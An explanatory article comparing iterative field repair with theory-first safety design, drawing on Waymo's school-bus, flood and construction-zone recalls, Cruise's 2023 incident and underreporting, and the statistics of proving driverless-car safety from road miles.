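# Iterative improvement and theory-first design for the safety of self-driving cars and other deployed AI systems

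## The two approaches and the systems they apply to

Engineers have two broad ways of making an AI system safe. In iterative improvement, they release it in a limited setting, watch how it fails and fix what went wrong. In theory-first design, they release it only after working out, by theory or proof, what would make it safe. Self-driving cars are a natural case for comparing the two because no other AI system has as long a public record of failures in real use and the fixes that followed.

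In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo changed the software in every affected car and filed a software recall, a formal notice to a safety regulator that a vehicle's software has a safety defect, which the maker repairs through an update. A year later the regulator, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo presumably knows more about its cars than it did before the incidents. It is much less clear what anyone has learned from the episode about AI in general, and about general-purpose models in particular. These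 are AI models, such as large language models, that people use for many tasks their makers did not list.

### Two ends of a range

The iterative approach consists of repeatedly releasing a system, observing its failures and repairing them. It relies on field feedback, which is information about how the system behaves in real use. A developer starts small, say with a few cars in one suburb, collects reports of what goes wrong, looks for the cause, changes the software, tests the change and releases again, usually to more cars or more streets. This works only if failures are visible, engineers can trace them to a cause, repairs do not break something else, and the harm that occurs before a repair is small enough to tolerate.

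The theory-first approach requires an account of why a system will be safe before anyone releases it. The strictest form is a formal guarantee, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification if stated assumptions hold. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A looser form is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For this approach to work, the specification has to capture what people want, the assumptions have to be true on the road, and the account has to cover the software that runs in the car rather than a simplified model of it.

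Hardly anyone uses only one approach. Engineers who iterate start with at least a rough theory of what makes driving dangerous and why a given failure happened. They also test before they release. Waymo runs closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads as it expands, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Theorists also depend on measurement. A proof that a car will always keep a safe distance needs a figure for how hard the car in front can brake, which has to be measured. If the car in front brakes harder than that, the two cars may collide even though the proof is valid.

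A regulator can also push a developer towards theory-first design. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. According to Paoletto, Waymo will have to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they return. The evidence must now come before the release, as in theory-first design, although it will most likely consist of test results rather than a theorem.

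### How a driverless car works

Self-driving software traditionally has three main stages. Perception turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction estimates what each object will do over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning then scores possible paths for the car on collision risk, legality, comfort and progress, and picks one. A further layer converts the chosen path into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

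Some of this software is learned and some is hand-written. A learned part is usually a neural network, a large set of numbers that a training program adjusts using examples until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, for example. Hand-written parts are ordinary code, such as an instruction to stay stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out. Developers mix the two in different proportions, and some train a single network to turn sensor readings into a path. The mix affects safety work because engineers can read a hand-written rule and sometimes prove things about it, but mostly have to judge a learned part by testing it on many examples.

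The stages also affect one another, as Waymo's explanation of the school bus fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows. The software already included features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the problem before. Then a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes computed that a taxi waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the taxi moved off. An engineer who tested the new prediction method only for accuracy, or reviewed the old planning feature in isolation, could easily have missed this.

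Driver assistance and driverless operation produce different kinds of evidence. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to watch the road and step in. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes Level 4 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At that level, the system does all the driving without a human ready to take over, but only in restricted areas or conditions, and it must bring the car to a safe stop if something fails. Waymo classes its own system as Level 4. A Level 2 car's safety record reflects both the driver and the system, so a good driver can hide a poor system, whereas a driverless car's record doesn't depend on anyone at the wheel.

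The restricted conditions are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which the developer intends the system to work. A developer can shrink this domain much faster than it can improve the software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving when and where such floods were more likely, while it continued to develop a final remedy. The restriction lowered the risk at once without making the cars better at dealing with floods.

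Waymo responded similarly to the construction zones, restricting freeway driving while it developed a software repair, according to NHTSA. Freeway rides later resumed, but after California's November order Waymo withdrew them again in every market that had them, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists those markets as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A fair reading of any safety figure therefore has to account for the domain the cars were operating in at the time.

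Driverless cars can still rely on human help. When the software cannot tell what it is facing, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who gives information or advice while the software continues to drive. The assistant can make mistakes. In January 2026, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, then drove on after an agent in Michigan wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals. Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 per 100 rides or one every 200 miles, according to state data that Hubbard analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

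Waymo, the leading American operator of self-driving cars, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027, as Stumpf wrote in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). It carries passengers in 15 US cities, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Hubbard counted about 357,000 a week in California alone in September. The cars covered 33.3 million miles in the state that quarter, nearly half of them with no passenger aboard. By late October the company's total had passed 300 million autonomous miles, as Fraga reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026). This mileage gives the iterative approach a great deal of field feedback. A fault that occurs once in a million miles would turn up about 33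 times a quarter in California.

### Alignment and distribution shift

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and the people affected by it actually want. The school bus fault can serve as a small example of misalignment. Waymo's designers wanted the cars to avoid blocking buses and to stay still while children might be crossing. When these aims conflicted, the software gave priority to not blocking buses, which neither the designers nor the children's parents would have chosen. The cars had correctly slowed or stopped for the bus, so this was not a failure of perception, such as mistaking a school bus for a lorry. The repair, as Waymo described it to NHTSA, changed which of the two aims came first.

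Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. For example, the expansion plans that Hong described include London and Tokyo, where traffic keeps to the left. A car coming towards you on your right is probably going the wrong way on an American road, but it is normal in London.

A simple formula shows why this matters. Let *p(s)* be how often a car meets a situation *s*, and *f(s)* the probability that it fails when it does. The overall failure rate *R* is then the sum over all situations:

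*R* = Σ *p(s)* × *f(s)*

In America *p(s)* for oncoming traffic on the right is close to zero, so this situation adds almost nothing to *R*, even if the car handles it badly. If the same software is used in London, *p(s)* becomes large and the failure rate could rise steeply. Developers would have had little warning from the American record, because it contained so few cases from which to estimate *f(s)*. They can easily foresee this shift and collect British data before opening a service, but the shifts that nobody has thought to list are more troublesome.

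The two approaches act on different parts of the formula. Iteration discovers failures roughly in proportion to how often they happen, so it deals with the common ones first and may leave rare ones in place for years. A theory-first designer tries to show that *f(s)* is zero, or at least very low, for every situation the assumptions allow, including ones no car has yet encountered. Narrowing the operational design domain brings *p(s)* close to zero for the excluded situations and leaves *f(s)* unchanged.

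### Two questions that are often merged

People arguing about self-driving cars and AI safety tend to conflate two questions: whether iteration makes the car itself safe, and whether what engineers learn on cars applies to general-purpose models.

The first question concerns a narrow system, an AI system built for one kind of task, and observation can partly answer it. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This is evidence that the cars crash less often than people do, but it is weaker evidence about iteration itself, because the study compared Waymo with human drivers, not with a fleet developed by another method. Testing before release, the restricted domain, the remote assistants and the repairs may all have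 contributed to the lower crash rate.

In the second question, the car is a test bed, a system on which researchers try a method to learn whether it will work on another, harder system. The answer depends largely on what is meant to carry over. The school bus repair itself does not carry over to a language model, which does not drive. A method for training a system from human judgements might, and so might practical knowledge about how to stage a release or check that a repair has held. Success with one of these would be weak evidence about the others.

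Iterative improvement may not transfer from self-driving cars to general-purpose AI models. Waymo could exclude flood-prone roads within a day, but users bring a general-purpose model tasks that its developers never listed and so cannot exclude in the same way. Witnesses and cameras can catch a taxi passing a school bus, while a model's plausible wrong answer may go unnoticed. Waymo's engineers could also identify the two conflicting aims and reorder them, whereas a large language model's priorities are spread across billions of learned numbers. Some alignment researchers argue that iteration cannot align very capable AI at all, because the first serious failure could be irreversible.

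Other differences favour the general-purpose model. Its developer can get field feedback from millions of conversations a day and can easily rerun a failed conversation thousands of times, while nobody can do the same with an incident on a real street. Someone can therefore consistently believe that iteration has made driverless taxis safer than human drivers but will fail for highly capable AI. It is also consistent to think that iteration will stall on cars once the remaining failures are very rare, but still work tolerably well on chatbots.

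## How failures on the road become repairs

When a driverless car makes a mistake, the developer usually has a detailed recording of it. To fix the problem, engineers have to notice the mistake, find its cause, recreate the event in simulation, change the software, check that nothing else got worse, release the new version in stages and monitor it for further mistakes. An error at any step can stay hidden until the next failure on the road. Waymo has had to describe several such repairs to NHTSA since late 2025, and its descriptions show where the process worked and where it failed.

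### From a recording to a cause

A driverless car stores what its sensors measured, which objects its software detected, what the software predicted they would do and which path it chose. Cameras and lidar produce far more data than a car can keep or upload, so developers set triggers, such as hard braking, a collision or a call for remote assistance, and save the full recording around each one. Other events may leave little data. For example, a taxi that rolls gently past a stopped school bus doesn't brake hard or hit anything, and it may never call for help.

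Next, someone has to find the event. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so staff could review only a tiny share of the driving. Programs search the logs, but only for suspicious patterns that somebody has thought of. Outsiders catch some of the events these searches miss. The NTSB noted that the school bus in the Austin incident of January 2026 carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Such cameras are probably one reason so many of the known violations come from Austin, and a road crew working at night is less likely to have one.

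Reviewing a single event may not reveal a fault, because the event could be a fluke. A rise in the rate of such events suggests that something has changed. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's field monitoring caught this, but the company told NHTSA that engineers identified the faulty behaviour only in October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. They later recognised the September event as the first known case.

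To find the cause, engineers run the recording through the software stage by stage and look for the first stage whose output doesn't make sense. A fault that begins with a new release probably comes from something in that release. The main risk is that engineers stop when they find a cause that explains all the recordings they have, and miss a different cause that leads to the same outcome.

### Testing a repair before it drives

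Engineers then rebuild the event in simulation. The simplest method is to replay the log: every other road user repeats its recorded movements while the new software drives the simulated car. This works as long as the simulated car behaves roughly like the real one. If the new software brakes two seconds earlier, the recorded lorry behind it doesn't react and runs into it, a crash that might never happen on a road. Engineers can instead let the other road users react, but then a program has to imitate human drivers, and a poor imitation can make a bad repair look good.

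Engineers may repair a fault by changing hand-written code or a learned component, such as a neural network. Changes to code are easier to confine to one place. To repair a neural network, engineers usually add examples of the situation it got wrong to the training data and retrain it. Retraining adjusts many parameters at once, so the network's behaviour can also change in situations unrelated to the fault.

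For this reason developers run regression tests. They run the old and new versions on a library of past events and ordinary drives, and look for anything the new version does worse. The library mostly contains situations that have already caused trouble. Waymo presumably ran these tests on its 20 August 2025 release, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. If so, the tests did not reveal that the new predictions would trigger an old feature for getting out of a bus's way.

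Shadow mode tests new software on the road without letting it steer or brake. The new software receives the same sensor readings as the software in charge, and the car's computer records what the new version would have done. Engineers then study the cases where the two versions disagree. Tesla popularised the term in 2016 for software that ran in the background while its customers drove.

If the August release had run in shadow mode beside its predecessor, the log would have shown some stopped school buses where the old version would have stayed put and the new one would have moved off. That would have been a warning before any car with the new software had passed a bus. Someone would still have had to find it among a huge number of harmless disagreements, such as a slightly different speed on an empty street.

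Shadow mode is better at testing single decisions than sequences of them. If the new software would change lanes but the old software, which controls the car, would not, the car stays in its lane. A second later, the new software is responding to a situation that its own choice would have prevented. The developer has to let the new software drive to find out whether the lane change would end well and whether the driver in the next lane would make room.

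### Releasing in stages and watching again

Developers usually give a new version to part of the fleet first, then to more cars if no problems appear. Suppose a new fault causes one failure every 100,000 miles, and the fleet drives two million miles a week. If every car had the new version, there would be about 20 failures in the first week. If only 5% of the cars had it, there would be about one. The staged release would prevent about 19 failures that week, but it would leave engineers with only one to notice and interpret. A fault ten times rarer would most likely cause no failures in those cars that week, so the engineers would have nothing to detect it by.

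The August release may be an example. Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September, about four weeks after the first driverless cars received it. The first event that the company later tied to the fault happened about a week after that. The earlier stage apparently involved too few cars, or too few encounters with school buses, to reveal the fault.

Developers also have to weigh releasing a repair quickly against testing it thoroughly. On 30 October 2025, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the school bus repair as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule. The first cars received it six days later and the last on 17 November. More testing would have kept cars with a known fault on the road for longer, while less would have raised the risk of introducing a new fault.

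After the release, engineers watch for the failure to return. They also need to know how often the cars have encountered the relevant situation since the repair. For example, a month without school bus violations is encouraging during the school year but means almost nothing in July, when few school buses are running.

### What companies have to report

Regulators have their own feedback loop, which depends on what companies report. Since 2021 a federal order has required companies that make or operate self-driving systems to report crashes to NHTSA, within days if the crash is serious. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, said the child had minor injuries, and filed the required report on 28 January.

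However, the order covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation on 17 October 2025, its file held one report from the media and none from Waymo. The agency inferred from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before. A California law that took effect in July 2026 closes part of this gap by letting police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

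A manufacturer must also notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect, and this notice starts a recall. The word "recall" is a little misleading for a driverless taxi company. Waymo owns every affected car, so it has no customers to contact, and it often installs the repair before it files the notice. In the school bus case, it finished updating the cars 23 days before filing.

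The notice is still useful because it commits the company to a dated, public account of what was wrong, which cars had the fault and when the repair was complete. A year later, NHTSA could sort the school bus incidents into those before and after the date Waymo had given.

### School buses

NHTSA's investigation began with a video from Atlanta. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street, halted, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, near children who were getting off. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more.

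Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating while Austin's school buses load and unload, as the school district had requested. She also asked whether Waymo had a software repair and would file a recall for it. Waymo agreed to the recall in early December. It said that its recent software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around the schools, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

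Waymo was probably right to be confident that its change of priorities had corrected the particular fault it had found. It had traced 12 citations to the fault, all from the 51 days between 25 September and 14 November. At the same rate, about 5.4 more would have followed between the end of the rollout and 10 December, when Waymo filed the recall. If citations arrive independently of one another, the probability of seeing none when 5.4 are expected is *e*^−5.4, or about half of one per cent. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence for the fix, because schools close for Thanksgiving, some citations may arrive late, and Waymo itself decided which ones to attribute to the fault.

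Cars kept passing school buses after the repair of November 2025. The best-documented later case happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a stopped Waymo car passed a bus after a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant had answered. The software's query was sensible, and the November repair could not have helped, because the error came from the assistant, a person in Michigan. Two days later the district reported another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

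On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query into the repair, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The blog could not check this claim and noted that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

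If Waymo's statement is correct, some change made during the winter may have worked better than the recall did. But the period since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. A remote assistant's mistake explains one of them, and there is no good public evidence of how many others had the same cause.

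### Freeway construction zones

The construction zone failures began in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place, including giving the cars better information about closures.

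It did not prevent seven cars from driving between the cones into freeway lanes under active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo gave two causes, which may have acted separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause could lead a car to make the wrong choice and drive between the cones to avoid a hazard in its own lane, even if it had detected the cones.

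Waymo again restricted freeway driving the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The software update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down whenever they detected they might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

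This repair was much broader than the one in April, and it included a fallback for cars that entered a zone anyway. Yet *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the later recall documents that eight closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Those last three appear to be the cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, which KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places in that week. A day later, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

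California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Potter noted that it was the company's second freeway halt in California that year.

Waymo reported 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, when its fleet was about a sixth larger. The counts are similar, but the June repair may still have had an effect. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, and nobody outside the company knows how many closures the cars met in either period. Some of the autumn events may also have involved cars outside the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the November recall covers the fifth and sixth. If the repair did lower the rate of events, the reduction was too small to satisfy the regulator.

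On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first, for closed freeway lanes, had no final remedy at the end of the month, and the cars stayed off the freeways. The second was for intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo completed that repair on 6 November, too recently to tell whether it will last.

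### Cruise and the report that left out the worst part

Waymo's problems became public largely because it filed reports and outsiders filmed its cars. The failure at Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, was in the information it shared.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Engineers from Exponent, a consultancy that Cruise hired, later found that the software had misclassified the crash as a collision with the side of the car. The taxi pulled over because it would normally move out of traffic after a side collision.

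Cruise learned of the dragging within hours. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated the company's conduct at Cruise's request, more than a hundred employees knew of it before staff met regulators the next day. In those meetings, staff tried to show a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

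California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash of this kind. The engineering repair was fairly quick. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over its incomplete reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

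The omission could have led to injuries involving other companies' cars. Any developer whose cars pull over after a collision needs to know that this can drag a person, and a regulator who knows it can ask every company to check. If the first company to see a failure doesn't report it, each of the others may learn of it only after one of its own cars injures someone.

### When a whole fleet fails at once

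Iterative improvement works best when a fault appears in one car and engineers repair it before many others meet the same situation. This doesn't always happen, because the cars share their software and therefore its faults. A company filing a recall reports what percentage of the vehicles has the defect. That may be a few per cent for a badly made brake part, but Waymo reported 100% for its school bus, flood and construction zone recalls.

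On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's software already treated dark signals as four-way stops. This usually worked, and the company later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some junctions, though, the software sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm what the car had detected. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and taxis stood waiting in junctions that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

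A remote assistance team can cope for months and then fail in an evening because a power cut can make many cars request help at once. Hubbard counted 161,824 remote assistance stops in California's data for the third quarter of 2026, an average of little more than one a minute across the state. If 500 cars each sent one request within the same ten minutes, the rate would be 50 a minute. A modest reserve of staff is enough when requests are independent of one another, but a reserve based on ordinary days is far too small during a power cut.

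Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively and with fewer requests for human help. That is a sensible repair for power cuts, but an earthquake or a mobile network failure could also prompt requests from hundreds of cars at once, and if the network failed, the requests might not get through. Testing one car at a time, even over millions of miles, would reveal little about this weakness, because it lies in the link between the whole fleet and the limited number of people who help it.

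### Repairs that seem to have held

Public records over-represent failed repairs, because a repair that works produces no further news. The repairs in two of Waymo's older recalls appear to have worked.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across the lanes, and the software mispredicted the pickup's path because it was pointing in one direction and moving in another. Waymo began updating its cars nine days later and finished in January 2024. The repair addressed the general problem of towed vehicles that don't move in the direction they point, so it should also apply to other trucks on other streets.

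In the other example, Waymo's cars had hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed several times. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, Waymo finished installing a software update that December, and a recall of 1,212 vehicles followed in May 2025. NHTSA closed the investigation two months later, citing the recalls and updates. The closure is better evidence that the fix worked than a company's own assurance, because the agency could have demanded more, as it has since shown with the school buses. It is hardly conclusive, since a light bump against a chain may cause too little damage for anyone to report it.

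### A kind of failure or only an instance

A simple sum explains how a repair can work while the failure continues. Let *H* be the rate at which cars pass stopped school buses, and let each λ be the part of that rate due to one cause:

*H* = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

Waymo's November 2025 update probably brought one of these terms, the wrong order of priorities, close to zero, but it did not change another, mistakes by remote assistants. New software can also add a term, as the August 2025 release did. Parents and regulators care about *H*, but an engineer working from a recording normally repairs a single λ. A company can therefore truthfully report that it has fixed the defect while the buses' cameras keep recording violations.

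A patch is more likely to fix a whole kind of failure when engineers can describe the cause without mentioning the place or object in the recording. For example, "the software mispredicts vehicles that point one way and move another" also applies to trucks that no Waymo car has encountered yet. Marking a planned closure on the map, however, does not make the next unannounced closure any safer. Engineers can test whether a patch fixes more than the original event by inventing variants of it, with other vehicles, angles and weather, and running the repaired software on those as well as the recordings that led to the repair.

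The school bus and construction zone recalls both came from errors in ranking one aim above another. The software put getting out of a bus's way ahead of staying still in the first case, and avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of keeping out of a construction zone in the second. Waymo repaired each error by reordering the aims involved. It completed the school bus repair six months before seven cars drove between the cones in the Bay Area, so whatever it learned from that repair about conflicting aims in general did not prevent the later failures. To repair the whole kind of error, engineers would have had to look for other pairs of aims that could conflict, including pairs that had not yet caused an incident.

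A repair's effect also depends on where it sits in the software. If a car refuses to pass a school bus until its own sensors confirm that the stop arm is in, neither a wrong prediction nor a remote assistant's wrong answer can make it pass on its own. However, some cars will hold up traffic by waiting behind a bus with a broken arm or something that only looks like a school bus. The rule also doesn't help if the sensors miss the arm. Withdrawing the cars from the freeways gives broader protection because it prevents every closed-lane failure there, including those whose cause nobody has found, but only while the cars stay away.

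## What road miles can and cannot prove

The obvious measure of a driverless car's overall safety is crashes per mile. It works well for common events such as scraped bumpers but poorly for deaths, which are so rare that a fleet can cover tens of millions of miles without one even if it drives no better than people do.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a fatal crash happens with probability *p* in any given mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet's true rate is below *p*, the fleet needs a clean record so long that a fleet with rate *p* would manage it by luck only 5% of the time:

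(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small, the fleet needs about 3/*p* miles.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) notes that 10,000 cars would take six weeks. In early 2026 Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months.

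A fleet needs fewer miles to show that it matches human drivers when the human death rate is higher. The American rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.4, a fleet with no deaths would need 214 million miles, compared with 275 million at the 2013 rate. A single death in the fleet's record would raise that 275 million to about 435 million.

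A fleet that meets this standard has only shown that it is no worse than people. Showing that it is better takes far more driving, because the number of deaths varies by chance. A count that averages 100 will often come out at 90 or 110, so nobody could reliably tell a fleet that averages 100 deaths from one that averages 95. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *λ*))²

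where *λ* is the fleet's true rate and *h* is the human rate. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the fleet better to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to show it. With 5% fewer it would need 215 billion, because the gap between the two rates is squared. If the fleet halved the death rate, a little over a billion miles would be enough.

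Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so demonstrating a 20% improvement in the injury rate takes only 161 million miles, which is less than Waymo has already driven.

### When the software changes

These formulas assume that the same driver covered all the miles. In a driverless fleet, the driver is the software, which changes with every release. A release can make the cars drive worse, as one of Waymo's did around school buses in August 2025.

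Suppose a company drives 4 million miles a week and replaces its software every six weeks, so each version covers 24 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that the version's death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is more than eleven times the human rate.

Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting the data would reduce statistical power, and that researchers have long pooled data from several manufacturers to study features such as automatic emergency braking. It also evaluates each new release separately before deployment. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's effect so far, but it is a weaker guide to the newest release. Counting the old miles in that release's favour requires an argument, based on tests and analysis of what changed, that the update did not make the car worse.

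### Combining miles with other evidence

The software engineering researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the general problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered systems such as aircraft controls, where the goal was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Nobody can test for that long, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

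Their argument also limits what anyone can infer from a clean record. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is roughly

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand without one is only one in two, and the chance of another ten thousand is one in eleven. Greater confidence requires good reason to trust the software before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that careful development, backup programs or proofs could justify the extreme confidence that aircraft software requires.

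Cars have an easier target than aircraft software. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, about 270 times less demanding than one in a billion hours. This is why driving a large fleet may be enough to show that the cars meet their target, even though testing could not show this for aircraft software.

Later researchers looked for a way to use prior evidence without trusting it too much. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues applied one such method, conservative Bayesian inference, to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The method lets an assessor state only a partial belief about the failure rate, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is no higher than *ε*." Many full sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence in the car's safety after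 the test.

For a test without failures, the least favourable choice is easy to find. It puts the assessor's confidence, *θ*, on the rate *ε* exactly, and the remaining doubt on a rate just above the target *p*, where a bad car is hardest to distinguish from a good one. After *n* clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the car meets the target is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

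Let *p* be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and *ε* a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car's death rate is no higher than *ε* needs about 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is no higher than *p*. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs 273 million, almost the same as the figure from the simple calculation, and one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million.

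Good prior evidence can thus save a fleet some 200 million miles of driving. But the assessor has to justify the 90%, presumably with test results, design analysis and the record of earlier versions, and a developer has an incentive to overstate it. The conclusion is also fragile, because a death at the end of those 69 million miles would lower the assessor's confidence from 95% to at most 16%.

### Failures nobody has seen yet

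Engineers also want to know how many kinds of failure are still waiting to be found. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a surprisingly simple answer. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about

*N*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of incidents so far and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If a fleet has had 200 incidents, and 30 kinds have each occurred once, the chance is 30/200, or 15%.

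We can see why this works by removing each of the 200 incidents in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 199. It will be missing in exactly 30 cases, those where the kind occurred only once. So 15% of the time, the removed incident would be of a kind new to someone who knew only the rest.

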